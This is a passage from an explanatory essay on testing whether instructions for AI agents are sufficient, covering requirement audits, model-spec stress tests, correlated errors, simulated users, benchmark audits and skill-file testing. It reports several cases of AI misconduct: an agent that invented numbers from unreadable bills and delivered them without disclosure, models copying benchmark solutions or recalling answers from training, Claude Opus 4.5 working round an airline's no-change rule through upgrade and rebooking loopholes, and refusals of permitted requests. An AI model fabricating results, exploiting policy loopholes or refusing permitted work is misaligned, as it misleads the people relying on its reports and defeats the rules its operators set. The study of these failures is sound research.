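Comparing programs can reveal differences only on the inputs tested. If a model instead translates a requirement into logic, a program called a solver can compare two translations over every state the logic can describe. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* applied this method to 64 safety requirements for a hemodialysis machine, which cleans the blood of patients with kidney failure.

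Claude Sonnet 4.6 translated each requirement five times. For every pair of translations, the solver looked for a machine state that one allowed and the other didn't. It found one for 12 of the 64 requirements (19%), including the two air-detection requirements described earlier. The model then used the disagreements to rewrite those requirements, repeating the process until the translations of each of the 64 matched.

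That doesn't mean that the new requirements are right. The rewriting stops when the translations agree, and they will agree on any definite statement, including one that the author would reject. Some of the rewrites clearly changed the meaning:

- The original said that a pump delivers a drug against clotting "at the set rate or set volume". The new text says "at exactly the set rate" and no longer mentions volume.
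- The original said that, once someone has confirmed that the dialyzer (the machine's filter) is empty, the blood pump cannot be started. The new text says that it cannot be "started or kept running", which may require the machine to stop a pump that is already on.

Either change might be what the engineers wanted, but the model could not determine which. The researchers include a final review by a person, and say they did not directly measure whether the logic matches the original intent. Nobody had established which of the 64 requirements were really ambiguous, so the rates of missed ambiguities and false alarms are also unknown. The paper's count of different translations may also be unreliable, because it lists 14 for the drug requirement although the method produces only five.

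Richter and Papadakis observed the same problem when they let GPT-4.1-mini ask questions. If its programs disagreed, it asked a simulated user about the difference, then tried again. On the ambiguous tasks, the share of correct programs rose from 36% to 51%. But the share of tasks on which all its programs agreed and were wrong also rose, from 23% to 49%. A question about an unusual input can remove the disagreement without correcting a more basic misunderstanding.

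If a model rewrote the manager's line as "refund every order that arrives after the promised date", all later runs would agree, and the shop would refund orders that were one day late. The manager should decide the disputed order herself before anyone rewrites the line.

### Stress-testing a model specification

Researchers have also used disagreement to test much longer instructions, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, which the company uses in training its models. For *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 requests that force a model to choose between two values. In one request, someone about to address a company's board asks for a paragraph, with no caveats, promising that moving to the cloud will "definitely" halve IT costs.

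Twelve models answered the requests: five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, one from Google and one from xAI. Another model scored each answer on each of the two values, from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it). To get the *disagreement score*, the researchers calculated the standard deviation of the twelve models' scores on each value and took the larger one. For example, if six models score 5 on a value and six score 2, the standard deviation is 1.5, the researchers' threshold for high disagreement. More than 70,000 requests produced substantial disagreement.

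Three models then judged whether the answers from OpenAI's models complied with OpenAI's Model Spec. At least two of the three flagged all five models' answers as non-compliant or unclear in 9.7% of high-disagreement scenarios, but in only 0.7% of low-disagreement ones. Zhang and colleagues argue that if five different answers all break the rules, the rules may be at fault. In some of these scenarios, helping would break a safety rule and refusing would break the rule to assume good intentions.

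These figures depend heavily on the judges. If a flag from any one judge is enough, the 9.7% becomes 49.4%. Pairs of judges agreed on about 72% of answers. On average they flagged 40% of answers, so judges flagging at random at that rate would agree 0.4² + 0.6², or 52%, of the time. A statistic called *kappa* measures how far agreement exceeds chance, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement:

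(0.72 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.42.

In one case, a parent wanted a science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change. One judge accepted the model's answer because it contained nothing false, while another objected that leaving out established science was itself inaccurate.

### A faulty text or different training

Disagreement among all twelve models is weak evidence against OpenAI's specification, because seven come from other companies with their own rules and training. The study found consistent differences between companies. Claude models tended to prioritize ethical responsibility, while Gemini models tended to prioritize emotional depth, and OpenAI's models and Grok tended to prioritize efficiency. Two models from the same company can also differ for reasons unrelated to any specification. Claude Opus 4 refused to write a study plan for synthetic biology, while Claude Sonnet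 4 agreed to, and the researchers attribute this mainly to a separate safety filter on Opus.

The five OpenAI models are a better test because they share a specification, but they differ in size and training. Difficult topics might also cause both more disagreement and more violations, even if the text were clear. The judges' disagreement is more direct evidence about the text, since each judge was given the whole specification. Zhang and colleagues checked examples and found that most of these disagreements came from different interpretations, not oversights. Some may still reflect differences in strictness, since Claude Sonnet 4 flagged 48% of answers and the other two judges about 36%.

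Some disagreements were harmless. When a user asked how to build weapons for self-defence, all five OpenAI models refused to explain how to make a gun, but only some suggested safer alternatives. The judges accepted every answer. The difference is a gap in the specification only if OpenAI cares which answer a user gets.

Agreement between models can also hide a problem. All five models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although the specification tells them to present views from across the range of opinion. Zhang and colleagues see a conflict between this instruction and the specification's rules on factual accuracy. The refusals could equally come from a habit learned in training that overrides a clear instruction.

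Researchers can separate the effect of a text from the habits of the models by testing the same models with and without the text. Grynets, Kostetskyi and Lyashkevych (2026), in *Measuring What a Specification Determines*, did this with an 18-document specification for moving database software from Oracle to PostgreSQL. Three AI implementers agreed 83.1% of the time without the specification and 83.8% with it. Repeating the comparison on a smaller sample typically changed the difference by 14.4 percentage points, so the 0.7-point rise is not evidence that the specification increased agreement.

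The specification also raised the share of output that loaded without errors from 72.0% to 97.3%. But the migrated software gave the right data in 19 of 42 checks both with and without the specification. Grynets and colleagues conclude that agreement alone is not a valid measure of a specification's quality, at least for current models.

The manager can run the same control on her line. Suppose every run escalates refunds above $500 and pays smaller ones. She deletes "escalate large refunds" and runs the same orders again. If the agent still escalates above $500, the limit comes from the model's defaults or from something else in its environment, and the next model may use a different limit. She should write "$200" into the line even though all the runs agreed.

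## Whether a result with one model holds for other models and for people

The manager could add models from other companies, or a few clerks, to learn whether agreement between runs comes from her line or from one model's habits. She could then put more trust in what they all do, though how much more is justified depends on whether they tend to make different mistakes.

### Whether several models count as independent followers

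*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) checks whether programs written by LLMs fail the same tests, as Knight and Leveson did with students' programs. Twelve models wrote programs for 224 contest problems, in five programming languages and with three styles of prompt. The models included GPT-4.1-mini, Claude 4.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3.2, but none of the strongest models of 2026.

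Suppose one program fails F₁ of T tests and another fails F₂. If their failures are unrelated, the average number of tests that both fail is

F₁F₂ / T.

By chance, two programs that each fail three tests out of ten would have 0.9 failures in common on average. They would fail exactly the same three only once in 120 times, so coincidence is an unlikely explanation if they do. Significantly more failures were shared than chance would produce in 65.9% of pairs on ordinary inputs, and in 71.8% on edge cases, such as the largest input a problem allows.

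The formula treats all tests as equally hard, but if three of the ten are hard for everyone, two programs with unrelated bugs may fail the same three. Analysing ordinary inputs and edge cases separately removes only some of this effect. But Nogueira and colleagues also read roughly 650 faulty programs and found that many had the same underlying mistake, even when they failed different tests. For one problem, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, mostly because they relied on overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, and ignored how the values were arranged on it. Similarly, one refund agent might mishandle a parcel left with a neighbour and another might mishandle an order that arrived in two boxes, both because the line never defines delivery. The manager should look for a common cause before she treats such errors as separate gaps.

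To measure how much additional versions help, the researchers let three or five programs vote on each test and calculated

(gain from voting) / (gain if failures were independent).

If single programs are right 80% of the time, three programs with independent errors might reach 90% by voting. If three actual programs reach only 84%, voting has gained 4 of the possible 10 percentage points, or 0.4 of the possible gain.

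| Programs voting | All combinations | Different models | Same model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.24 |

Mixing models helped, but going from three models to five did not raise the share. Varying the prompt also made little difference, even though one prompt style asked for unconventional solutions. So the manager can't turn one model into several independent followers by telling it to approach her line in a new way.

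These problems had precise statements and a single correct behaviour, so the results measure whether models make the same mistakes, not whether they interpret a gap in the instructions the same way. Nogueira and colleagues consider such problems the best case for independence between models and expect no more of it with messier software. That is reasonable for mistakes, but models could be either more or less independent when instructions have gaps. Models that make the same programming errors may interpret a vague word like "late" differently, but if a fraud rule is missing, they all lack the same information.

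*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to what the manager needs to know, because it recorded whether models gave the *same* wrong answer to multiple-choice questions. When two followers make the same mistake, she sees no disagreement between them. The study compared 71 models on 14,042 questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, whereas random choices would have matched a third of the time. In a second set of results, from 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

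Models from the same developer had more errors in common, as did models with the same underlying architecture. But models from different developers can also share errors. One model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two.

They also found that more accurate models had more errors in common, even when the models came from different developers. Nogueira and colleagues found instead that stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models. The studies measured different things, which may explain the conflict. Strong programmers avoid simple bugs that weaker ones share, so they fail fewer of the same tests, but when two strong models both get a question wrong, they may still choose the same plausible wrong answer. Mistakes in the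 answer key could also contribute, since two accurate models that both gave the true answer would be counted as sharing an error. Neither study shows how far today's strongest models share errors.

Shared errors also affect tests in which a model serves as the answer key. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the grading model marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. It therefore overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company. Likewise, if a checking model misreads the manager's line in the same way as her agent, it will approve the agent's misreading.

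### Whether a pass survives a change of model

In a study published in final form in July 2026, Yang and colleagues found that models often meet unstated requirements by default but may stop doing so after an update. For 65% of the requirements, at least one combination of model and prompt met the requirement even though the prompt didn't state it. An author who tries a few combinations and keeps one that works may therefore be relying on a lucky default.

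To see whether models keep meeting unstated requirements after an update, the researchers compared three versions of GPT-4o and three of Llama 3, Meta's open model. After an update, accuracy fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the share for stated ones. An author can't tell in advance which unstated requirements will be affected.

Changing the prompt has a similar effect. Across different prompts, the rate at which models met a requirement varied more than twice as much when the prompts left it out as when they stated it. If the manager's agent happens to avoid orders under fraud review, adding an unrelated sentence about late deliveries could change that.

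The manager might not notice the error for a long time. Yang and colleagues calculate the chance that one output reveals an unstated requirement by multiplying the chances that the requirement applies to the case, that the agent violates it there, and that the reader notices. Suppose one order in 50 is under fraud review, the updated agent wrongly pays half of those, and the manager always spots the error. Each order she inspects then has a 1% chance of revealing the error, so she would have to inspect 299 orders for a 95% chance of seeing it. If she has already thought of the rule, she can save one order under fraud review and run it five times after each update, which would reveal the error about 97% of the time.

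As noted earlier, models follow long lists of requirements less reliably, so writing down every requirement may not end the dependence on defaults. Conflicts between requirements explain only part of the drop. For GPT-4o, compliance with a request to use analogies and examples fell by 81.3% without any obvious conflict. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may follow long lists more reliably.

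Yang and colleagues therefore tried leaving requirements out. A search program switched each requirement on or off in the prompt and looked for the combination that best satisfied all the requirements, including those left out. Accuracy rose by 3.8% on average and the prompts became 41% to 45% shorter. The shorter prompt suits only one model, so the researchers recommend rechecking every requirement whenever the model or the prompt changes. The manager could safely use this method for the tone of her agent's emails. She should keep the fraud rule in the text even if her current model follows it without being told, because a lapse after the next update would cost money.

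### Simulated users and real ones

Researchers often test agents with a model that plays the customer. In τ-bench, a widely used set of customer-service tasks, the simulated customer reads instructions to, for example, book a one-way flight from New York to Seattle, and then talks to the agent. Giving the same instructions to real people shows how well a model can replace them.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators on 165 of these tasks. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. Its success rate was higher with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%.

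Simulated customers made the agent's job easier by volunteering details and cooperating when it made mistakes. A real customer might start by asking for help with a return, while a simulated one gives a name, an email address and an order number in the first message. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's. More capable models were not reliably better at imitating people. A prompt written to make GPT-5-mini more lifelike moved some of its habits closer to people's but lowered its overall similarity score from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

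The results also suggest caution about the experiments described earlier in which agents questioned a simulated client. Those clients always replied, and real clients may give shorter or less complete answers, so agents might recover less of the missing information from them than they did in the experiments. Zhou and colleagues add that claims about real users still need to be checked with people, even when several simulators agree.

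Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that tests with simulated customers can both underestimate and overestimate how often a model succeeds with people. They chose 18 shopping tasks of varying difficulty, based on how often GPT-4o had succeeded in five attempts with a simulated customer. With Americans, it succeeded in 30.8% of attempts on the tasks it had failed all five times, and in only 39.0% on those where it had succeeded three times out of five. The first difference may be partly due to how the researchers chose the tasks. Five failures in a row probably involve some bad luck, and a sixth simulated attempt might have succeeded too.

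Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers, and decided who was responsible for each failure. The customer was the main cause in 62.2% of failures with people and 40.0% with simulators. They attribute the difference to the ambiguity, misunderstandings and partial compliance that people introduce, whereas simulated customers seem to follow their instructions more precisely. These percentages are shares of failures, so they don't show how often people or models misread an instruction overall.

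Results also vary among people. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of attempts by speakers of Standard American English but 39.4% of those by speakers of African American Vernacular English, and the gap remained after the researchers controlled for age, education and experience with AI. A handful of similar clerks therefore can't represent every human reader, and neither can one simulator.

Models are even less reliable stand-ins for people when the test depends on what people see. In *What Would GPT Click*, Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic (2026) asked GPT models where they would click on a screenshot to complete a task, and compared the answers with the clicks of 3,431 participants in twelve real studies. The pattern of clicks differed significantly from people's in 53% of tasks. A newer model and more detailed descriptions of the participants didn't help much. All three researchers work for UXtweak,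 which sells a platform for user research, so they have a commercial interest in the result.

Models do resemble people in some kinds of reading. *Garden-path sentences* lead readers toward a wrong interpretation that the end of the sentence corrects, as in "While the clerk was writing the refund went through". *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled* (2025) reports that people and models struggle with similar sentence structures, and that some models' difficulties correlate strongly with people's. A person or a model might therefore catch a badly built sentence in a prompt, but this doesn't show that either would know what a shop expects.

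### People and models following the same instructions

No one seems to have given people and AI agents the same agent instructions, with known gaps, and compared which gaps each exposes. The nearest evidence comes from office work. In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) gave 16 tasks to 48 professionals, three per task, and to four agent setups. The agents' success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower than people's.

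One task was to design a company's web page. Two-thirds of the professionals made pages that also worked on phones and tablets, while every agent made a page for laptops only. Wang and colleagues suggest that people know from experience that employers usually want pages to work on all these devices. If the client did want that, testing the instructions with one of those professionals would not have revealed that they left it out, and every agent would have delivered the wrong page.

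Agents also failed when the instructions were good enough. In another task, workers had to copy figures from photographed bills into a spreadsheet, which people found easy. One agent could not read the bills, so it invented plausible numbers and delivered the spreadsheet without mentioning the problem. Rewriting the instructions would not have enabled it to read the bills, although telling it to report unreadable files might have led it to disclose the failure. Comparing the agent with a person quickly shows that the instructions were usable.

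The comparison between agents and professionals has two weaknesses. The agents date from 2025 and some used GPT-4o, so current agents would probably do better. The professionals could use any software they liked, and about a quarter of their work involved AI tools, so some of the human results came partly from models.

Directions for finding a place allow a cleaner test, because the follower either reaches the goal or doesn't. In *On the Evaluation of Vision-and-Language Navigation Instructions* (2021), people followed directions through a virtual building, and some of the directions contained deliberate faults, such as wrong turns, imaginary landmarks and skipped steps. In *Less is More* (2021), people reached the goal 75% of the time with directions that other people had written, 36% and 42% of the time with directions from two older models, and 71% of the time with directions from a newer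 model.

In *VTInstructor* (2026), a model followed the directions. It reached the goal 61.6% of the time with human-written directions, 63.3% with directions from the system the paper introduces, and 21.7% with directions from Claude Opus 4.6. The paper warns that results from a single fixed follower can't show that generated directions are better than human ones. They also can't show that Claude's directions were bad for everyone, since people might have followed them easily. Comparing the 61.6% with people's 75% would not show how models and people differ as followers, because the experiments used different versions of the task. No study seems to have given people and models the same directions under the same conditions.

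When the manager runs the clerks' test orders through her agent, she can learn most from the orders that only the clerks or only the agent handled as she intended. If only the clerks succeeded, she asks them what they relied on, and if it is a fact or a rule, she adds it to the line. If only the agent succeeded, she checks whether its prompt or tools gave it something the clerks lacked.

### People and models as reviewers

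Sometimes an author wants criticism of a text before anyone follows it. *UnexpectedParrots* (Hazra, Clark and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of getting criticism of a survey about AI-generated misinformation. In the first, six people took the survey for $25 each, with instructions to criticise every question. In the second, Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed the questions directly. In the third, a model answered the survey as 50 invented people with different backgrounds, and a second model checked their reasoning for signs of problems with the questions. Four of the paper's authors then rated the criticisms from 0 (wrong or irrelevant) to 3 (essential).

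| Source of criticism | Problems reported | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Six people | 103 | 1.53 |
| Direct review by a model | 34 | 2.31 |
| 50 simulated participants | 82 | 2.44 |

Only two of the six people offered any criticism, and a larger or more expert group might have done better. The average ratings of the two model-based methods did not differ significantly, but the simulation found 49 important problems that direct review missed, while direct review found 11 that the simulation missed. The simulation's results may be partly due to its second model, which was a newer version of Claude and worked from a list of common survey faults.

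One survey question was how often people had come across AI-made content in the past 30 days. Simulated participants who knew little about AI reasoned that they would not recognise such content, and answered "Rarely" or "Not sure". Those who knew a lot answered "Often". Both groups were reporting their ability to spot AI content rather than how much of it they had seen. Hazra and colleagues argue that simulated participants don't have to be realistic for the simulation to be useful, because conflicting readings of a question are a reason to examine it, whoever produces them.

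A case from Ethiopia supports them. A survey there asked women who owned no phone whether "that phone" had an active SIM card. The simulation flagged the question, and the researcher running the survey recognised that her team had already had this problem in the field.

Other comparisons also suggest that models can find more possible problems than experts do, but that some of the problems they report are not real. *Synthetic Heuristic Evaluation* (2025) reports that a model identified 73% and 77% of the usability issues in two apps, while five experts together identified 57% and 63%. In *Can GPT-4o Evaluate Usability Like Human Experts?* (2025), 24.3% of the issues GPT-4o reported were false alarms, possibly because it assumed problems in a system it had not used.

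The manager could have a model read the refund line as a new clerk, an accountant and a fraud investigator, and explain how each would handle the same orders. She would then turn each plausible objection into a test order and run it through her actual agent, since the agent may not interpret the line the way the simulated readers do.

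## Audits of tasks written for AI benchmarks

The written instructions for an AI benchmark task have to be sufficient on their own, because a model usually can't ask the author questions during the test. Many models attempt the same task, and hidden tests are used to grade their answers. When good models keep failing a task, someone eventually checks whether the task itself is flawed. These checks reveal gaps that authors left by accident, unlike experiments in which researchers remove information on purpose.

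SWE-bench, a programming benchmark from 2023, has had the most scrutiny. Each task comes from a reported problem that one of 12 open-source Python projects later fixed. The model gets the report and the code from before the fix. The tests that check its solution come from the fix, and the model never sees them. The people who wrote the reports weren't trying to make them sufficient, since they could discuss the problem with the project's developers.

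### How developers screened SWE-bench

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 Python developers checked 1,699 SWE-bench tasks. Three developers separately rated each task from 0 to 3 on whether the issue description was underspecified and on whether the tests would reject valid solutions. A rating of 2 or 3 meant that the task should be discarded. Developers first had to pass a trial based on 50 tasks that OpenAI's engineers had rated.

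The developers flagged 38.3% of the reports as underspecified and 61.1% of the tasks as having unfair tests. OpenAI discarded 68.3% of the tasks for these or other serious problems and chose 500 of the rest to form SWE-bench Verified.

In one discarded task, a user of the scikit-learn library had noticed that a function ignored its "copy" setting and asked, "Is there anything I am missing?" To pass, a model had to make the function warn users that the setting was out of date, using the exact words that the project's developers had settled on in a discussion the model couldn't see.

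The shares are high partly because one developer's objection was enough to flag a task. If no two developers ever objected to the same report, the average developer would have objected to only 13% of the reports. OpenAI accepted that this rule would remove some good tasks, but the screening also removed many impossible ones. GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the Verified set, and scores rose even among tasks of similar estimated difficulty.

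At least 22.8% of the tasks (61.1% minus 38.3%) had unfair tests even though nobody had flagged their reports as underspecified. Reading the report alone would have been misleading for these tasks, because the mismatch is visible only when someone compares the report with the answer key.

### Faults that the screen missed

Three readers had approved every task in the Verified set. Epoch AI, a research group, found 85 tasks that none of five leading systems could solve. It examined 40 of them by hand and found that some were still faulty.

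OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a larger audit, covering 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any problem they raised. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks, or about 82, so at least 16% of the 500 tasks in the whole Verified set have serious faults.

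One of the faulty tasks concerns pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of Python programs. The task is to make the diagrams show each value's type, such as "a : String", and the report gives a short example. But the tests begin by loading a function called `get_annotation`, which does not appear in the report. A model can show the types correctly and still fail because it gave the function another name.

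The pyreverse report is probably clear to a reader, and it may well be sufficient, since the person who asked for better diagrams had no reason to care what a function inside the program was called. If so, the fault is in the tests. About 49 of the 138 tasks had tests that were too strict in this way.

About 26 more tasks had tests for behaviour that their descriptions left out. In one, the project had fixed three problems with a mathematical function at once. The tests cover all three, but the task describes only one. Whether this counts as a gap in the instructions depends on whose intention matters, because the person who reported one problem may not have known about the other two. OpenAI first called this type of fault "wide tests" and later renamed it "underspecified prompts".

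The original screen was still useful. Even a good screen can leave many faulty tasks behind if there were enough of them to begin with. This one removed about 1,160 tasks. If only half of those were faulty, and the 82 were the only faulty tasks that remained, the developers caught 580 of 662 faulty tasks, or 88%.

OpenAI's other reason for abandoning the Verified set was that models had seen some of the answers in training. All the leading models it tested could reproduce the original fix, or details of the task's text, for at least some tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the text did not explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, the model recalled that the project had added it in about version 4.1. A model that can draw on information the author had but left out of the text may succeed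 even when the text is insufficient, so its success is not evidence that the text is sufficient.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks, then audited it as well. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated each flagged task and a researcher made the final judgement, finding 200 broken (27.4% of the 731). In a separate review, five engineers examined each flagged task and found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories.

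The agents could run the tests and study nearby code, which helped them recognise ambiguities that a follower could resolve from the environment. That may be why they flagged fewer tasks than the engineers did. But the agents also seem to have missed some faults. The engineers chose "tests that check too little" as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents chose it in 4.1%.

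Tests that check too little are also the hardest kind of faulty test to find by looking for failures. In its audit of the Verified set, OpenAI examined only tasks that o3 had trouble with, so it could have missed a task that every model passed with incomplete work. Similarly, if an answer key omits the manager's fraud rule, an agent that ignores the rule can still pass, and a review of failures could miss the omission.

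### Having a person attempt the task

The developers who screened SWE-bench judged the tasks and estimated how long each fix would take, but they were not asked to solve them. METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, paid outsiders to write tasks for its tests and usually required someone other than the author to try each one. METR's *Quality Assurance* says that this person should be skilled in the field but know nothing about the task beyond the prompt. They work with the same files, software and restrictions as the agent would, log their progress, and answer a list of questions afterwards. METR's reason for the rule is that first versions of tasks often have faults, such as missing files.

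For tasks too long to attempt in full, METR accepts a shorter test. The tester reads the instructions, explores the files and tools, notes anything confusing or missing, and describes how they would approach the task. The author may give hints to speed up the work. If the tester misinterprets the instructions, the author considers changing them. Testers probably find fewer problems this way, because they can describe a sensible plan without reaching the decisions where a gap in the instructions would matter.

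*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) confirmed that every task in the study was possible by having a person complete it at least once. This is limited evidence that the instructions were sufficient, because METR's own staff made many of these attempts and may have known what the author had in mind. One success is also little evidence of how often other people would succeed. Skilled contractors often failed, and on the longer tasks fewer than half of their attempts succeeded. METR attributes most of these failures to causes other than the instructions. Some contractors lacked the right expertise, and the pay scheme encouraged them to guess quickly or give up and move on to another task.

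Benchmark builders seldom report how many tasks they dropped because people couldn't follow them. METR comes closest to doing so for a set of 71 very short tasks, such as choosing the file most likely to contain a password. Three or four employees tried each task, and METR removed five (7%) that more than one employee had failed. Those five may have been ambiguous or just hard.

METR also compared people who knew a project with people who had only the text and the code. It gave real problems from one of its own code bases to the project's maintainers and to outside programmers. The maintainers then scored the solutions. A score of 1 meant that they could use the work unchanged, and 0.25 meant that it needed small corrections first.

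| Problem | Maintainer | Outside programmer |
|---|---|---|
| A missing file, with the full error message | 5 minutes, score 1 | 81 minutes, score 1 |
| "Currently the hierarchical bootstrapping does not reweight runs" | 20 minutes, score 1 | 113 minutes, score 0.25 |

The second text reports a problem with a statistical calculation but doesn't specify what weights to use. The outsider needed more than five times as long and still didn't get it quite right. The comparison covers only a handful of problems, and part of the difference comes from knowing the code, not from gaps in the text. Still, an author who times herself doing a task from her own instructions will badly underestimate how much work it is for anyone else. An agent doing that extra work would produce a longer log and cost more to run.

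For some newer benchmarks, reviewers both read the tasks and attempt them independently. For *DataSpace* (2026), a data analysis benchmark, at least two reviewers solve each task and finalize their answers before seeing how those answers differ from the reference answer. The manager takes the same precaution when she decides her test orders before seeing what the followers did.

Other benchmarks report how many tasks passed review. For *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which covers office work in business software, experts checked whether each description unambiguously covered everything the tests would check. Only 45% of candidate tasks passed, many after two or three rounds of changes. *SkillsBench* (2026), a benchmark for skill files, accepted 87 of 400 submissions (22%) after automatic checks, human review and trial runs with agents. Neither figure separates rejections for unclear instructions from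 rejections for other reasons, such as unrealistic tasks.

SkillsBench also requires every submission to include a reference solution that passes all the tests. This checks that the files and tests work, but it can't reveal gaps in the instructions, because whoever wrote the solution already knew what the tests required.

### Terminal-Bench after its review

Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of work done by typing commands, has gone through several rounds of checking. Users found faults in the first version. One task required agents to download a YouTube video, and a method that worked one day could fail the next because YouTube kept changing its bot defences. Merrill and Shaw (2025) explain in *Introducing Terminal-Bench 2.0 and Harbor* that people and language models put substantial work into verifying each task for the second version. The reviewers also looked for ways to cheat.

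*Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of an 89-task benchmark after users filed more than 50 fault reports within months of its release. The maintainers repaired 28 tasks, including 16 (18% of the benchmark) in which the instructions and tests disagreed. Others relied on software or websites that had since changed, or allowed too little time or memory. More review before release could have caught most of the disagreements, but not the later changes to software and websites.

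One task was to make a database query run faster. The tests required the database file to remain identical to the last byte, but this requirement was missing from the instructions. According to Terminal-Bench (2026), the instructions also specified the PostgreSQL dialect for a query, while the tests required Spark SQL.

Five tasks accounted for most of the change in scores. Agents passed each of them at most 15% of the time before the repairs and more than half the time afterwards. In one, the pass rate rose from 5% to 80%. Here too, much of the apparent failure to follow the instructions came from faulty tests, which had often rejected valid solutions.

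Time limits also misled testers. Even after the repairs, more than half of failed attempts ended because the agent ran out of time. With GPT-5.4, one harness scored about 20 percentage points above another, but most of that difference disappeared when the agents had much more time. So before the manager looks for a gap in her instructions, she should check whether the agent ran out of time.

Buchanan and colleagues also measured how well AI auditors spot faulty tasks. Their system reads the task, runs the reference solution and proposes repairs to the maintainers. In a test without web access, it flagged 20 of the 28 tasks that the maintainers repaired, along with about 15 that they left unchanged. The system had helped to choose the repairs, so these figures may overstate its accuracy. A fairer test used 34 tasks from another benchmark, which people also reviewed by hand. The system flagged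 14 tasks, and the reviewers agreed about 12 of them. The faults it missed included an incorrect reference answer and a question with two plausible right answers.

When a task's instructions and tests disagree, either can be changed. Z.ai, an AI company that had already repaired 11 of the tasks, added what the tests checked to the instructions. Terminal-Bench's maintainers more often changed the tests to accept any correct solution, because telling agents what the tests expect can give away part of the answer. The manager, by contrast, wants her instructions to give followers the answer. If her key says that a $250 refund must go to a supervisor and a follower pays it instead, she should add that rule to the instructions.

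In version 4.0, also released in 2026, Terminal-Bench's maintainers fixed 19 more tasks and removed eight, two of them because of unresolved problems with quality or compatibility. Their version numbers now distinguish changes to prompts, which require everyone to run the tasks again, from changes to the tests alone, which only require regrading old runs. The manager could likewise save money by keeping the logs of her test orders and checking them against the new key whenever the fraud team corrects it.

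### A policy followed to the letter

Models can also expose a gap by finding a solution that the author never considered. τ²-bench, a successor to the τ-bench customer-service tasks, gives an agent an airline's written policy, which forbids changes to basic economy bookings. When a customer with such a booking asks for a different flight, the answer key lists refusal as the correct response. But the policy also allows customers to upgrade their cabin. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, upgraded the booking first and then changed the flight, which the ban no longer covered.

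Anthropic called this solution "insightful (and legitimate)" in its announcement (quoted in a blog post by dave-engineer, 2025), but called it a loophole in the system card, its longer report on its tests of the model. The system card also describes a second loophole, in which the model treated cancelling and rebooking as something other than a change. It says the model seemed to act out of empathy for customers in difficulty (quoted by thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.5*).

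Both descriptions are reasonable, because the policy doesn't explain what the ban is for. Selling an upgrade serves the ban's purpose if the airline wants customers to pay more for flexibility, but defeats it if the airline wants basic economy passengers to stay on the flights they booked. The rule against changes is clear, so a reader looking for vague words would have found nothing wrong. A less capable agent would have refused and matched the answer key, and the gap in the policy would have gone unnoticed. Buchanan and colleagues give the same reason for rechecking benchmarks after release, which is that better models find valid solutions that the original tests reject.

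The refund line has a similar weakness, even in its longer version. The agent must send any refund above $200 to a supervisor, but if an upset customer is owed $300, it could pay $150 twice and still follow the wording. The manager can close this loophole by applying the limit to the total refunded on an order. She could also explain that the rule is there so a supervisor approves any large loss before the money leaves the shop. That would give the agent a reason to reject workarounds she hasn't thought of, such as sending a $300 replacement instead of a refund. When she repeats her test orders with a new model, she should read how it handled the ones it was supposed to refuse.

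## Instructions in deployed agents: testing practice, surveys and accidents

People audit benchmark tasks because AI companies use them to compare their models, but nobody will audit the manager's refund instructions, so she has to test them herself. The easiest way is to have a new session of the model she plans to deploy follow them, which also avoids the differences between an agent and a colleague. Anthropic introduced skill files in October 2025 and recommends this kind of test to people who write them.

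### Testing with a fresh model

Anthropic's *Skill authoring best practices* describes a way to write and test a skill file with two instances of Claude. The author first works through a real task with "Claude A" in ordinary conversation and notes what she has to explain repeatedly. She then asks Claude A to put those explanations into a skill file and cut anything Claude doesn't need to be told. "Claude B", a fresh instance with the file loaded, does similar tasks while she watches. If Claude B misses something, she tells Claude A, which suggests a revision.

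When working through real cases, the manager only has to recognise a mistake, whereas writing from memory requires her to think of the rule in advance. If Claude A proposes refunding an order under fraud review, she will object, and her objection puts the rule into the conversation. But this works only if the cases include an order under review.

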